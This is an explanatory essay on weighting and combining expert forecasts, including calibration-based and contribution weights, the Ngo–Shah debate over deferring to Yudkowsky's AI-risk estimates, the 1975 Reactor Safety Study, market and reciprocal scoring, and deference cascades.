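Calibration affects the product much more than information does. If the overconfident expert, whose calibration score is 0.002, had three times the information score of the expert with a calibration score of 0.83, their weight would still be less than 1%. The model lowers an overconfident expert's weight but does not correct their ranges, so someone whose middle values are excellent can lose almost all influence because their ranges are too narrow.

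### How well the classical model works

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) had found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 of those studies were statistically accurate.

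Performance weights look best when analysts test them on the same questions they used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that, on that test, they beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues used a harder test, setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and scoring the result on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 42 of 49 studies. They produced combined distributions that were slightly less well calibrated than those from equal weights, but considerably narrower.

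Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the differences between experts were just luck. They randomly shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the real differences had been luck, a panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in about two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

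This is strong evidence that experts differ in how well they judge uncertainty, although it comes from the model's inventor and his collaborators. It is weaker evidence that the weights matter much for a single best estimate. Averaging the experts' medians gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as using performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times as large as using equally weighted ones. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining whole distributions. In the salmonella study, the average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of the combined distribution was close to 200 with either equal or performance-based weights.

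The weights for a particular panel can also be very unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, that weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests support the method in general but not the weights it gives to a specific panel.

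Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into small differences in the calibration score. They describe two imaginary experts who give identical answers, except that one gets four middle values exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the model counts an exact hit as falling in the lower interval. Hanea and Nane also point out that when every expert is badly calibrated, the least bad one can receive all the weight, and they think equal weights are much better in that situation.

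### Contribution weights

An expert's individual score may be a poor guide to how useful they are to a group. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore ask how much worse the group would have done without that person:

contribution = average of (group's score with the person − group's score without them).

The average covers every resolved event the person forecast. Forecasters with negative contributions get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their contributions.

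A forecaster with a bad score can still improve a group's forecasts. Suppose two of ten events happen. Four people give every event a 20% chance, so each has a Brier score of 0.160. A fifth person gives 90% to six events, including the two that happen, and 10% to the other four. Because four of those six events don't happen, this person scores 0.330, which is worse than always saying 50%. But adding the fifth person to a simple average improves the group's score from 0.160 to 0.146. The average rises to 34% on the six events and falls to 18% on the others, so the group benefits from the fifth person's ability to tell the events apart, while averaging with the four cautious members reduces the overconfidence.

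The same example shows that the method can give one person too much weight. The four cautious people give the same estimates, so removing any one of them would barely change the group's score, and their contributions are close to zero. The fifth person would therefore get about 92% of the weight, and the group's score would worsen to 0.294. A positive contribution shows only that the group benefits from having the person at their present weight, here 20%, not that it would benefit from giving them more.

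This problem should be smaller in large crowds, where many people share the weight. Budescu and Chen first tested their method on forecasts of 104 current events by 1,233 volunteers on a website. They calculated contributions for the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, of whom 220 typically had positive contributions. They then tested different weights on events they had left out when setting them, using a scale where 100 is perfect. Contribution weights scored 88.3, the simple average of the 420 people's forecasts scored 83.7, and weights based on individuals' past scores scored 77.4.

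About 60% of the improvement came from dropping the people with negative contributions, and the rest from weighting those who remained. When Budescu and Chen used the logarithmic score instead, contribution weights closed only 7% of the gap between the simple average and a perfect score, compared with 28% before. The weights beat the simple average on 71 of 90 later events, but did worse on economic questions.

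The second test used professional forecasts of European inflation and growth, and the gains were smaller. A forecaster who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly would have scored 57.2. For inflation, the simple average scored 57.9 and contribution weights scored 61.0. For growth, both did worse than the even spread.

Some of the inflation forecasters were like the fifth person in the example. Of the 76 who made at least ten forecasts, 15 had average scores worse than someone who knew nothing would have got, but still helped the group on average. They tended to do well in some periods and badly in others, which Budescu and Chen attribute to their relying on signals that were informative only at certain times. Another 39 had poor scores and made the group worse. A poor score therefore usually meant that a forecaster hurt the group, but roughly one in four of the forecasters with poor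 scores helped it.

The best result, 62.6, came from an unweighted average of the top six contributors. Budescu and Chen chose six after trying every group size, so 62.6 probably overstates how well the method works, but the result fits the small example. Once they had chosen a small group of useful people, giving some of them extra weight made the forecasts worse. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later tested contribution weights in a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, the research team behind the superforecasters, the method works best when the crowd already contains expertise.

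### Why these methods fail for a single catastrophe

Cooke's model depends on good test questions. According to Hanea and Nane, the best ones ask for predictions in the same field as the real question, and questions about known facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort. Analysts can test an ice-sheet specialist on recent measurements of ice. They can test someone who warns about AI on the pace of AI progress, but a good result would be little evidence of whether a very capable AI would kill everyone. Cooke's model is also designed for estimating quantities. The version for events that either happen or don't needs many more test questions, and Hanea and Nane note that analysts have rarely used it.

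Members of a panel may also share the same mistake. If the four people who said 5% all took the figure from one source, the panel contains only two opinions. Giving each opinion half the weight raises the linear average from 23.8% to 52%, and the log-odds average from 19.2% to 70%. But if four followers of the fifth member join the panel and repeat the 99%, weighting all nine people equally gives averages of 57% and 78%, although nobody has added information. Contribution weights can reduce the influence of people who repeat a mistaken view, but only after events have exposed the mistake.

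Forecasts of human extinction will never resolve in time to help set a weight. Budescu and Chen suggest that a new forecaster could start with a constant weight, such as an equal share, and that the forecaster's contributions should gradually replace it as their forecasts resolve. Someone who forecasts only extinction would keep the starting weight indefinitely. The fifth member of the panel would stay at 20%, and the listener would still not know whether that was too much or too little.

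## When the exact probability changes the decision

Someone unsure how much weight to give the panel's fifth member can still act if every reasonable weight leads to the same choice. In the comments on *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah disagreed about how often that happens. Ngo held that big questions involve so many possible ideas that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ones to take seriously, and that exact credences matter much less. Shah agreed about researchers, because their job is to come up with new ideas, but thought the numbers mattered to people who had to make decisions now, such as a funder wondering whether to move nearly all its biosecurity money to AI, or an organiser choosing what newcomers to AI safety should read first.

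Garfinkel sided with Shah. He told Ngo that their community had largely settled whether to take AI risk seriously, and now needed to know whether the risk of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

### Ngo's calculation

Ngo thought that very few decisions are simple enough to depend on one or two numbers and also sensitive to the range of credences in dispute. Suppose Yudkowsky's probabilities for his biggest claims are twice what they should be, so that claims he calls 90% likely come true 45% of the time. That would be a serious fault in a forecaster, adding about 0.20 to his Brier score on those claims, more than miscalibration added to Forecaster B's. But estimates of what a grant will achieve in a field like AI alignment are so uncertain that a factor of two should rarely change a decision to fund it.

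Ngo worked through another of Shah's examples, an imaginary organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems. He assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right, and that Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90% probability while Ngo gives them 10%. A funder who deferred entirely to Yudkowsky would then value the organisation nine times as highly as one who deferred entirely to Ngo.

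Nobody in the discussion was recommending either extreme, however. Ngo compared a funder who treats Yudkowsky like any other researcher with one who corrects him for overconfidence and then gives him a large weight. He assumed for simplicity that all the other researchers share his own 10%, and took 0.1 as the first funder's answer. The second funder's answer is

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205.

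The funder gives Yudkowsky a weight of 0.3 and multiplies his stated probability of 0.9 by 0.5 to correct for overconfidence. Everyone else gets the remaining weight of 0.7, and their probability is 0.1. The second funder therefore values the organisation about twice as highly as the first, which Ngo considered a small difference.

The arithmetic is right, and one of the simplifications works against Ngo. A funder who treats Yudkowsky like everyone else still gives him some weight. In a group of ten researchers with equal weights and no correction, this gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which is very close to 0.205.

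But the small ratio depends on the other researchers' estimate of 10%, which can rise at most tenfold. If they had given Yudkowsky's claims a probability of 0.1%, the second funder's estimate would be 13.6%, or 136 times theirs.

### Shah's reply

Shah called this a crazy way to work out cost-effectiveness. He compared it to choosing between a charity that treats children for parasitic worms and one that gives poor families cash. Suppose one person is 70% sure that the supporters of deworming are right and another is 50% sure. The ratio of those probabilities, 1.4, doesn't show how much more good deworming does than cash.

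His own calculation concerned biosecurity. If AI kills everyone, work that prevented human extinction by disease will have achieved nothing lasting. So if p is the probability of extinction from AI,

value of the work = (1 − p) × its value if AI does not kill everyone.

At 99.99%, the figure Shah had heard for Yudkowsky, biosecurity work matters in only one case out of 10,000, so it keeps only 1/10,000 of its value. At Shah's own estimate, which was below 50%, it keeps more than half. The two values therefore differ by a factor of at least 5,000, or almost four orders of magnitude, as Shah said.

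This arithmetic is also right, given that the funder cares only about preventing extinction. A funder who also wants to prevent millions of deaths in an ordinary pandemic next year would lose much less by believing Yudkowsky.

### Why the answers differ so much

Shah compared what a funder would do after adopting one person's estimate outright, while Ngo averaged several people's. Averaging removes most of Shah's factor of 5,000. If the funder gives 30% of the weight to someone who says 99.99% and the rest to people who say 50%, the average chance that AI doesn't kill everyone is

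0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35,

compared with 0.5 if the funder ignores the first person. Biosecurity loses only another 30% of its value. (Averaging log-odds would lower the chance to about 6%, so the pooling rule matters here.) Shah had a reason for considering outright adoption, though. Garfinkel had written for readers who might be doing exactly that, and Shah thought any criticism of the essay should deal with them.

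Ngo and Shah also measured different things. Ngo varied only the probability that Yudkowsky is right and assumed everyone agreed on the benefit if he is. Shah compared the health organisation with all other alignment work. He guessed that Yudkowsky expected better health and project management to let him cut the risk by about 10 percentage points, and expected the rest of the field, even fully funded, to cut it by at most 0.01 points. That would make the organisation 1,000 times as important as everything else. Shah would have called it 10 to 100 times less important than everything else, so his estimate and Yudkowsky's would differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Ngo had found a factor of nine at most for the same project. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much for his own research, and Shah acknowledged that his figures were second-hand.

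Ngo's best objection to Shah was that a funder can't sensibly adopt one of Yudkowsky's estimates without the others that go with it. Yudkowsky thinks AI is by far the greatest danger, but Ngo inferred that he also thinks money can do very little about it. Shah replied that Yudkowsky's views imply some ways to spend money, such as paying influential people millions of dollars to spend a week on the arguments, or trying to copy a human brain into a computer before anyone builds superhuman AI. If Shah is right, a funder who believed Yudkowsky might cut biosecurity funding without giving any of the savings to ordinary alignment research.

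Another commenter gave a different reason why a factor of two could matter. In nuclear policy, every available strategy might make war more likely or worse, and in AI, people sometimes push in opposite directions on the same high-stakes issue. When the possible benefit and harm are nearly equal, a small change in probability can change whether a grant is expected to do good or harm. Ngo answered that altruistic people should mostly avoid such projects in alignment and look for ones where the expected benefit exceeds the harm by a wider margin. Private donors can often do that, but governments have to choose a nuclear policy even when the margin is narrow.

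### Combining advice instead of probabilities

By July, Ngo had turned his side of the argument into a general proposal, *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022). It considers someone who has to act on several worldviews, such as ideologies, scientific theories or the perspectives of particular people, and has no time to merge them into one. The usual method is to average the worldviews' probabilities and then decide. Ngo proposes first working out the best action under each worldview, and then combining those recommendations.

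He illustrates a problem with averaging by imagining a student who is thinking of applying to MIT. One adviser thinks the student would very likely get in and very likely regret it. Another thinks the student would almost certainly be rejected, but would love it there. Suppose the first gives a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy there if admitted, and the second gives the reverse. Each then thinks the chance of getting in and being happy is 9%. If the student averages the two answers to each question, both come to 50%, and the chance of getting in and being happy becomes 25%. Neither adviser thinks applying is worth much effort, but the averages make it look far more promising.

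The student could avoid this mistake by averaging only the advisers' final answers of 9%. Ngo recognises this, but thinks people usually average question by question. He also sees a problem with averaging final estimates of value, because worldviews may have no common unit for comparing, say, cultural change with technical research. Even with a common unit, one worldview's enormous estimates of benefit can determine every decision. If one adviser says a project is worth 1,000 units and the others say 0.1, the average is about 300 when the first adviser has 30% of the weight, and still about 10 with 1%.

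Under Ngo's proposal, a person would:

- estimate how useful each worldview's advice is, based on its record;
- find out which decisions each worldview cares about most;
- combine the advice into one plan, giving each worldview more say over the decisions it cares about.

He pictures a parliament in which each worldview has votes in proportion to its weight and can concentrate them where they matter most to it. A delegate for Yudkowsky's views might trade all influence over ordinary research grants for control over a few unusual projects. Worldviews that disagree about spending can also divide the budget. Open Philanthropy, a large funder that considers several worldviews plausible, has divided its giving on similar grounds. The forum discussion *the train to crazy town* contrasts this diversification with choosing whatever has the highest average value across worldviews, and points out that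 the two can lead to very different actions.

Ngo's method puts less emphasis on calibration because overconfidence may not change a person's advice. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 90% chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend working on its safety, and so will someone who gives it 50%. Conversely, a person can be accurate and give poor advice. Someone who never believes extreme claims will usually be right, but may miss one opportunity that matters more than all the errors they avoided. Ngo would therefore give more credit for predictions that were new and roughly in the right direction than for precise calibration.

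The nanotechnology example works because 50% and 90% are both high enough to justify the same work. At 0.1%, the recommendation might well change. So whether overconfidence affects advice depends on the decision being made, and Ngo's argument doesn't show that overconfidence rarely affects it.

### Objections to the proposal

One reader thought Ngo was going in the wrong direction, because his method uses the advice each worldview gives without examining the claims behind it. The reader argued that a worldview usually consists of a few claims about how the world works, and makes no strong predictions about most things. People can therefore combine worldviews fairly easily by using each where it applies. When two of them conflict, as they do over how hard it is to make AI safe, a person should ask where each claim has held before and which of them fails in this case, and should admit to not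 knowing if they can't find out.

Ngo agreed that it's better to examine the arguments behind advice when people can. His method was for people who mostly can't but still have to act, and he thought two people with contradictory beliefs might recommend compatible actions. The reader then wondered whether Ngo disagreed with them at all. A funder with a month to study Yudkowsky's case should spend it on the arguments, as the reader recommends, because they may find a neglected insight that Yudkowsky's advice doesn't mention. A funder who has to decide tomorrow will probably have to weigh at least some of the advice without examining the arguments behind it.

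Shah objected that past advice is much harder to judge than past beliefs. In the comments, he rated three ways of choosing whom to follow, scoring each out of ten for how easy it is to assess and how well it predicts the person's future usefulness.

| What the funder judges | Ease of assessment | Link to future usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5 | 3 |
| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 |
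| Likely results of past advice | 1 | 7 |

These are Shah's rough impressions, and Ngo disagreed with some of them. Shah gave coherence a 5 for usefulness and calibrated credences only a 2, partly because top experts are often overconfident even when they understand their field very well. He also thought Yudkowsky's past advice was fairly easy to judge, since it mainly got people working on AI alignment earlier.

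Shah agreed that this effect was probably good, but wasn't sure how large it was. Several machine learning researchers had dismissed AI risk to him as a crazy idea of Yudkowsky's. Bostrom might have published *Superintelligence* anyway, and Yudkowsky's forceful style might have led people to work on the wrong problems. Ngo's essay concedes part of this objection. A person may receive advice on a dozen subjects and act on only one, which leaves the rest of the advice untested.

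Shah thought Ngo's model was reasonable but denied that it made the weights unimportant. Lowering a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the whole budget away from it. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles its budget, or doubles the number of newcomers whom organisers introduce to AI safety through Yudkowsky's work. Ngo replied that alignment researchers didn't know how to use more money at the time, but Shah pointed out that people and political influence were scarce too. A small error in a weight moves only a small share of a divided budget, but it can reverse an all-or-nothing decision.

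### Finding the probability at which the choice flips

A reader choosing between two options can first work out the probability at which both options would be equally good. If every plausible estimate is on the same side of that probability, the reader can choose without deciding whose estimate is best. If the estimates fall on both sides, the choice depends on which forecasters the reader trusts.

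Suppose a foundation wants to reduce the chance of human extinction this century and can make only one grant, to biosecurity or to AI safety. It believes that disease has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that the biosecurity grant would remove one hundredth of that danger. It thinks the AI grant would remove one thousandth of the danger from AI. These figures are invented. Since humanity has to survive both dangers, each grant adds the following to its chance of survival, where p is again the probability of extinction from AI:

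biosecurity grant: 0.01 × 0.01 × (1 − p)

AI grant: 0.001 × p × 0.99.

The two are equal when p is about 9.2%. The table gives each grant's benefit in chances per million, using estimates from the dispute and the 2022 tournament. The estimates don't all describe exactly the same event, but they are close enough for the example.

| Estimate of the risk from AI | Biosecurity grant | AI grant |
|---|---|---|
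| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 99.6 | 3.8 |
| 4% (within Garfinkel's range) | 96 | 40 |
| 20% (Christiano) | 80 | 198 |
| 47.5% (half of 95%) | 52.5 | 470 |
| 95% (a guess at Yudkowsky's estimate) | 5 | 941 |
| 99.99% (second-hand figure for Yudkowsky) | 0.01 | 990 |

The value of the biosecurity grant falls by a factor of 500 between the last two rows, but the foundation should choose AI in both cases. Halving Yudkowsky's 95% doesn't change the choice either, as Ngo would expect. Garfinkel's and Christiano's estimates differ by only a factor of five, but that is enough to reverse the decision. So the foundation needs to decide whether to trust Garfinkel or Christiano, but not whether Yudkowsky meant 95% or 99.99%.

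The foundation can calculate a break-even weight in the same way. If it averages Garfinkel's 4% with Yudkowsky's 95%, the result reaches 9.2% when Yudkowsky's estimate gets about 5.7% of the weight. If it first halves his figure to correct for overconfidence, his estimate needs about 12%. A foundation that would give his estimate at least 20% of the weight should therefore choose AI with or without the correction, and one that would give it no more than 5% should choose biosecurity.

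This assumes that Yudkowsky agrees about what the AI grant would achieve. Suppose he thinks it would do only a hundredth as much as the foundation expects. At 95%, he would value the AI grant at 9.4 chances per million, still more than the 5 he would give biosecurity. Garfinkel, if he accepts the foundation's figures, values the AI grant at 40 and the biosecurity grant at 96. If Yudkowsky has 20% of the weight, the average values are about 34 for AI and 78 for biosecurity, so the foundation should now choose biosecurity. It would need to give Yudkowsky about 93% of the weight before AI had the higher average. In this case, Ngo's warning against borrowing one number at a time matters much more than the correction for overconfidence.

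How much the foundation loses by choosing wrongly also depends on the true risk. If the risk is 8%, the foundation loses only about 13 chances per million by choosing AI, because the grants are almost equally good at that point. If the risk is 20% and the foundation chooses biosecurity, it loses 118 chances per million. The foundation should therefore put more effort into deciding whom to trust when the plausible estimates lie far apart on opposite sides of 9.2% than when they all lie close to it.

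It may also find that investigating the AI grant is more useful than investigating the forecasters. If the AI grant would remove one hundredth of the danger from AI, the same fraction that the biosecurity grant would remove of the danger from disease, then the AI grant becomes the better choice at a risk of 1% instead of 9.2%. Of the estimates in the table, only the superforecasters' would still favour biosecurity. Finding out what the AI grant would achieve could then settle which grant to fund without anyone having to decide whether Garfinkel or Christiano is right about the risk.

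## Practices that record the two kinds of credit separately

The foundation would have an easier choice if someone had already recorded the quality of each forecaster's arguments separately from how far to trust their numbers. The US nuclear regulator did this in 1979 for an estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. A team made that estimate, so the case can't show how to judge an individual's temperament or past forecasts. But the reviewers faced the familiar problem of judging a pioneering analysis with a probability that nobody could check.

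### The Reactor Safety Study

Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, recounts that in the 1950s some experts refused to give any probability for a catastrophic reactor accident, because doing so would suggest that it could be calculated. In the 1960s a contractor put the yearly chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion, and the Atomic Energy Commission decided that such figures would not help.

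In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a much larger study with a team of more than 50. The team used fault trees, diagrams that start from a failure, such as a reactor losing its cooling water, and work back through the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Analysts who know how often each part fails can then calculate how often the whole system will. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time, both should fail together one time in 10,000. That figure is far too low if one botched maintenance job can disable both pumps, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

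The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, published the team's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) with a reassuring press release. It put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion per year. After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the executive summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis.

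Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. (One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever justify great confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already shown.) But they could not tell whether the study's probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. The study team had given no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which pushed the estimate up, and had dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, which probably pushed it down. The reviewers were certain the stated range of error was too narrow, but could not say by how much. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that no one could measure whether they were.

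The reviewers also criticised the NRC for neglecting some of the study's most useful results. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks of cooling water and human error contributed a good deal to the overall risk, but the NRC's research and regulation still did not adequately reflect this.

In January 1979, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a policy statement accepting the review (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC judged each part of the study separately.

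| Part of the study | Reviewers' judgement | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-tree method | Sound | Supported wider use |
| Relative importance of different accidents | A real achievement, too little used | Allowed comparisons where the data were good enough |
| Overall probability of an accident | Error range greatly understated | No longer regarded it as reliable |
| Executive summary | A poor description of the study | Withdrew its endorsement |

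The NRC also told its staff to send out the study only with the review and the policy statement, so that new readers would get the analysis and the warning about its numbers together.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. An indicator light led the operators to believe the valve had closed. They shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC had concentrated on large leaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size. Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to small leaks in 1975, although it had not foreseen this exact sequence and had studied reactors of other designs.

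The accident supported the team's insight much more than its number, since a single meltdown is weak evidence of how often meltdowns happen. The number may still have been reasonable. The electricity industry's research institute argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's figures were at most four times too optimistic, and most likely too pessimistic. According to Bartel, a 1990 government study with 15 more years of data reached similar results and found plants somewhat safer than the 1975 study had. Even if the team was roughly right, the evidence it had in 1975 did not justify such a narrow range of error.

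### Rewards for questions and explanations

Reviewers can give separate verdicts only on finished work. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose that forecasting tournaments treat questions, explanations and forecasts as separate products from the start, and reward each one. A participant could then become a "super-question-generator" or a "super-persuader" without being a superforecaster. Karger and colleagues expect generalists to make better forecasts, and specialists to think of better warning signs but to raise more false alarms.

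A good question about a distant catastrophe is one that people can answer soon and whose answer should change their minds. To find such questions, the organisers ask skilled forecasters how likely the catastrophe would be if the answer were yes, and how likely if it were no. They then calculate

evidence ratio = gap between the two average forecasts / average spread of the forecasts for each answer,

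with a small constant added to the spread. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series has a ratio of about zero as a question about AI risk, because neither answer would change anyone's forecast. The event also has to be reasonably likely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would make human extinction by nuclear war far more probable, but forecasters are unlikely ever to see that answer. A deadly naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but would barely change the risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested this approach on the debate about AI risk by asking experts to produce linked sets of such questions.

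A question based on a neglected insight may get a poor evidence ratio at first. Suppose only one of ten forecasters knows why a yes should raise the risk from 2% to 30%, and the other nine say 2% whatever the answer. A yes then raises the average forecast from 2% to 4.8%, but the forecasts after a yes are so spread out that the ratio is below 0.7. If everyone agrees that a yes to a duller question would raise the risk from 2% to 4%, give or take a point, that question gets a ratio of 2. The person with the insight therefore has to explain it before the organisers grade the question.

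Karger and colleagues would pay for explanations according to how much they improve other people's forecasts. If a reader goes from probability p to probability r after reading an explanation, it earns

(p − y)² − (r − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the improvement in the reader's Brier score, and the organisers average it over all the readers.

A tournament using this rule could reward the early warner of nuclear war for improving readers' forecasts even if the warner's own forecasts scored badly. Suppose the warner's argument moves readers from 1% to 9%, and that when arguments this good are available, the event they warn of happens 9% of the time. The explanation gains about 0.152 per reader when the event happens and loses 0.008 when it doesn't, an average gain of 0.0064. If the warner says 50% every time, the warner's own Brier score is 0.25, worse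 than the average of 0.088 for readers who never heard the argument and 0.082 for those who did.

Even a good explanation earns no points if readers ignore it. In the 2022 tournament, neither side persuaded the other much, so even a correct explanation would have earned very little. A persuasive but misleading explanation loses points only once the outcome is known, which is too late when the forecast is about extinction.

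### Market scoring rules

A market can also pay people for improving a probability. In an ordinary betting market, someone with unusual information needs another person to bet against, and for obscure questions there may be nobody. The economist Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes market scoring rules, which avoid this problem. The organiser posts a probability that anyone may change, and each person who changes it receives

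score of the new probability − score of the old probability

once the outcome is known. The payment can be negative. With many participants the rule works like a market in which the organiser always takes the other side of a bet, and with only one it works like an ordinary scoring rule.

Suppose the score is $100 times the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. An early mover sees a posted probability of 2% and has a good argument for raising it to 10%, but is too confident and raises it to 90%. The mover does this for 100 events, of which 10 happen.

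| Change | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't | Total for 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | +$161 | −$8.52 | +$843 |
| 10% to 90% | +$220 | −$220 | −$17,578 |

The first step is profitable if more than about 5% of such events happen, so the mover can be wrong nine times out of ten and still profit from the insight. The second step is profitable only if more than half of them happen. Anyone who notices the mistake and moves the probability back to 10% earns the $17,578 that the early mover lost. The sponsor pays only for the overall change from 2% to 10%, however many people move the probability in between. This is why Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, says that estimates from groups cost no more than estimates from individuals.

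The separation works much less well for one event. If the event happens, someone who recklessly went past 10% gets $381, while someone who stopped there gets $161. If it doesn't, both lose money, even though the second person was right to go to 10%. One result is therefore not enough to fairly pay a forecaster who warns of a single catastrophe.

The order of trades also matters, because a second person who independently discovers the same argument finds the probability already at 10% and earns nothing. Because the rule rewards moving the probability but not explaining the move, a trader may keep the argument secret to reuse it on another question. Karger and colleagues prefer to ask forecasters directly, partly because earlier research found that this tends to be more accurate than markets on questions that take months or years to resolve, and partly because it is better at identifying skilled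 forecasters.

Public forecasting projects don't always pay people more for better forecasts. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes a project called DAGGRE, which ran about 100 questions on foreign events at a time and had roughly 300 users a month. DAGGRE paid its users, but their pay didn't depend on performance.

### Reciprocal scoring

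Reciprocal scoring does not depend on how a question resolves. The organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams and reward each team for predicting the other team's median forecast. They can announce the scores the next day, even for a question about 2100.

Rewarding two teams for giving the same answer may lead them to look for the most accurate answer rather than guess popular opinion, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*. If each team expects the other to be trying for accuracy, its own best strategy is to do the same. The organisers have to rule out other ways of agreeing, such as collusion or everyone choosing an obvious round number.

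Karger, Monrad and colleagues (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) tested the method on questions with known outcomes. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and rewarded others for accuracy with a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that predicting other forecasters can make people work as carefully as predicting events does. It is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because the teams may share a mistake that no outcome has exposed.

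Reciprocal scoring can also penalise a neglected insight. Suppose one team discovers an argument that justifies 9%, but expects the other team to miss it and say 1%. The first team will get the best score by saying 1%, which hides the estimate its argument supports. Exchanging explanations before a second round would help, because each team would then have to predict what the other will say after reading the argument. Karger and colleagues suggest such a round for judging policies. They also suggest an exercise in which each team predicts where the other thinks forecasters are most likely to be surprised.

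Teams can use the same method to estimate how much a policy would reduce a risk. Each team predicts the other's estimate of the reduction if the policy began immediately, which leaves out the question of whether politicians would adopt it. The foundation in the earlier example could estimate the effect of its AI grant this way, although no outcome will ever confirm the estimate.

### Deference cascades

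Most people will never enter a tournament, but they can still separate the two kinds of credit when they talk about a risk. If they don't, a group can repeat one person's estimate until it looks like a consensus.

Suppose ten people give estimates in turn. The first says 50%, and each of the other nine would say 1% from their own reasoning alone. If each of the nine announces the average of their own 1% and all the numbers they have heard, the second person says 25.5%, and so does everyone after that. The third column shows what happens if each person also announces their independent impression and later speakers average only those.

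| Speaker | Others hear only adjusted views | Others also hear independent impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 3rd | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| 5th | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| 10th | 25.5% | 5.9% |

In the first case, a newcomer meets nine people who say about 25% and one who says 50%, and would never guess that nine of the ten privately favoured 1%. This is a deference cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, which makes the view seem better supported to the next person. *Dangers of deference* (2022) adds that members of such a group make the same mistakes at the same time and leave many other possibilities unexplored.

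Stating both numbers stops the cascade in this example. TsviBT recommends this habit and several others in *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a sequel to the post that started the 2025 dispute. One is to name the person you are deferring to. Someone who can't defend a claim can say that they trust Carol on the subject, and that anyone who wants to persuade them otherwise should debate her. Critics then know whose argument to answer, and a successful answer can reach everyone who relied on that argument. People who defer can also say what would make them stop, such as Carol making visible errors that matter to her case.

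Another practice is to say where an argument came from. TsviBT imagines someone saying that a drug causes brain bleeds. A listener who knows the field has little to respond to. If the speaker names the study, the listener may be able to reply that its analysis was wrong. Citing the source also keeps listeners from counting one argument several times, and it credits the person who had the insight, whatever anyone thinks of that person's probability estimates.

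Cotton-Barratt points out that long chains of deference are also slow to correct. If the person at the start changes their mind, people further along may keep repeating the old view for some time. He is less worried about a group that openly defers to one expert report or prediction market, because everyone can see that the group is deferring.

These habits would have helped a lot in 2022, when readers passed around guesses and second-hand figures for Yudkowsky's estimate. If he had published a dated statement of both his independent impression and his all-things-considered view, readers would have known which number he thought others should act on.

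### Costs and objections

Most people have time to form an independent impression on only a few questions. If everyone had to state one, many would make up a number, which would add noise to the average. TsviBT accepts that investigating a question properly takes a lot of work and considers it respectable just to say "I'm deferring". One commenter on *Dangers of deference* went further, arguing that delegating one's beliefs saves a great deal of effort and probably makes them more accurate, as long as one delegates to mainstream thinkers and not to contrarians. This advice is sensible on most subjects, but it would have led people to miss the case for AI risk when only a few contrarians were making it.

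Even an honest independent impression may not be independent, because someone who has heard a famous estimate of 50% can't easily work out what they would have thought otherwise. Karger and colleagues recommend collecting forecasts and reasons from each team member before any discussion, which is easy in a tournament but hard in ordinary life.

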